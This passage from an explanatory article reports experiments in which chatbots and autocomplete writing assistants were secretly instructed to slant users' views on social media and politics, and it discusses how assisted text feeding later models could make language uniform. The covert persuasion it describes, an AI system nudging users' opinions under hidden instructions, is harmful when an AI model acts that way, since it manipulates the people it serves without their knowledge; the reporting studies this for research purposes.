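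The rarity of the chatbot's arguments explains only part of the gap between covert instructions and open conversation. The covert instructions raised the share of people who saw those arguments by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those people was about 0.034/0.51 = 0.07 standard deviations. That is only a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. A passing remark in a chat about household bills is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

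Timing may explain some of the rest. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, while many people had last seen a covert argument days or weeks earlier. Among people whose chatbot had a chance to raise the topic in the previous 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations. A fading effect would produce this pattern, though these people may also have differed from the others in other ways.

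Users rated even this cautious chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder might persuade more people, but it would also be easier to catch. Open persuasion is also less effective when people suspect a motive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, report that ChatGPT was less able to correct people's economic misconceptions when they thought it was politically biased.

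### Why a few minutes of writing can matter more

Slanted suggestions moved people by about 0.2 standard deviations in a few minutes, while a slanted chatbot moved them by only 0.034 in eight weeks. Both kinds of influence were covert. The main difference is probably that participants in the writing experiments were given a topic, so they all had to think about social media or the death penalty for several minutes, and a new argument could appear whenever they paused.

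Velez and colleagues ran a smaller test that supports this explanation. Before the main experiment, they paid their users to discuss social media with the chatbot. They secretly instructed it to present social media favourably to a random half of the users and to give the others a balanced view. The slanted version made attitudes 0.17 standard deviations more favourable, close to the effect Jakesch and colleagues found on almost the same question. Three weeks later, the effect was 0.10 standard deviations. Covert persuasion can therefore work once people spend time on the subject. Search users also choose the subject themselves, which may be why chatbot answers to one-sided queries changed their beliefs so easily.

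Suggestions made while a person is writing may influence them in a way that conversation doesn't. In a conversation, a person can see that someone else is making the argument and can discount it if they distrust the source. When the runner accepts a suggestion, it becomes part of her letter, under her name. This would fit the failure of the warnings, although no experiment here has compared suggestions and conversation on the same topic.

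The effect on a population depends on how many people encounter a slanted assistant while writing or talking about the issue. If 5% do and each moves by 0.2 standard deviations, the average shift is only 0.01 standard deviations. Politics is also a small part of what people discuss with chatbots. In an analysis by Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, about 5.75% of US conversations in one week of September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting (cited by Velez and colleagues).

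Suggestions built into an email program could reach some people that a chatbot can't. For example, a runner may have no reason to ask a chatbot about road closures, but if she emails her council about them, the suggestions will appear anyway.

### When assisted text trains the next model

Companies train language models on text that people write, some of it now with help from older models. This feedback loop could make language more uniform over time, but only under certain conditions.

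Suppose 60% of people naturally open a letter with "I hope you are well". An assistant trained on their letters suggests this opening to everyone because it is the most common, and a quarter of the other writers accept. The phrase now opens 70% of letters, and the company trains its next assistant on them. If people's own habits haven't changed, the new assistant will make the same suggestion to the same people and the share will stay at 70%. But if people's habits shift to match the letters they read, 70% will use the phrase without prompting in the next round, and a quarter of the rest will accept the suggestion. The share will then rise to 77.5%, and it will pass 90% in the fifth round.

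It therefore matters whether people carry a model's patterns into what they do without it. The people who judged faces did, at least within one session, and the trend in speech suggests that some speakers may too. Agarwal and colleagues measured participants' style only while the suggestions were on, so the participants may have gone back to their old style afterwards. None of these experiments trained a new model on text that people had written with an earlier one.

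A loop like this could also spread improvements, as the accurate algorithm in the dots experiment suggests. If an assistant corrects a common factual mistake, fewer people will repeat it and it will appear less often in the next model's training data. The danger is greater for things like style and opinion, where there is no right answer to correct the model against.

A company that runs a writing assistant can record which words each person typed and which they accepted from its suggestions, as Agarwal and colleagues did. It could then give the accepted words less weight in training, or leave them out. That wouldn't work for most text on public websites, because a finished page doesn't show which words were suggested. Companies could rely more on pages from before ChatGPT's release, but those pages don't reflect how people's language and opinions have changed since.
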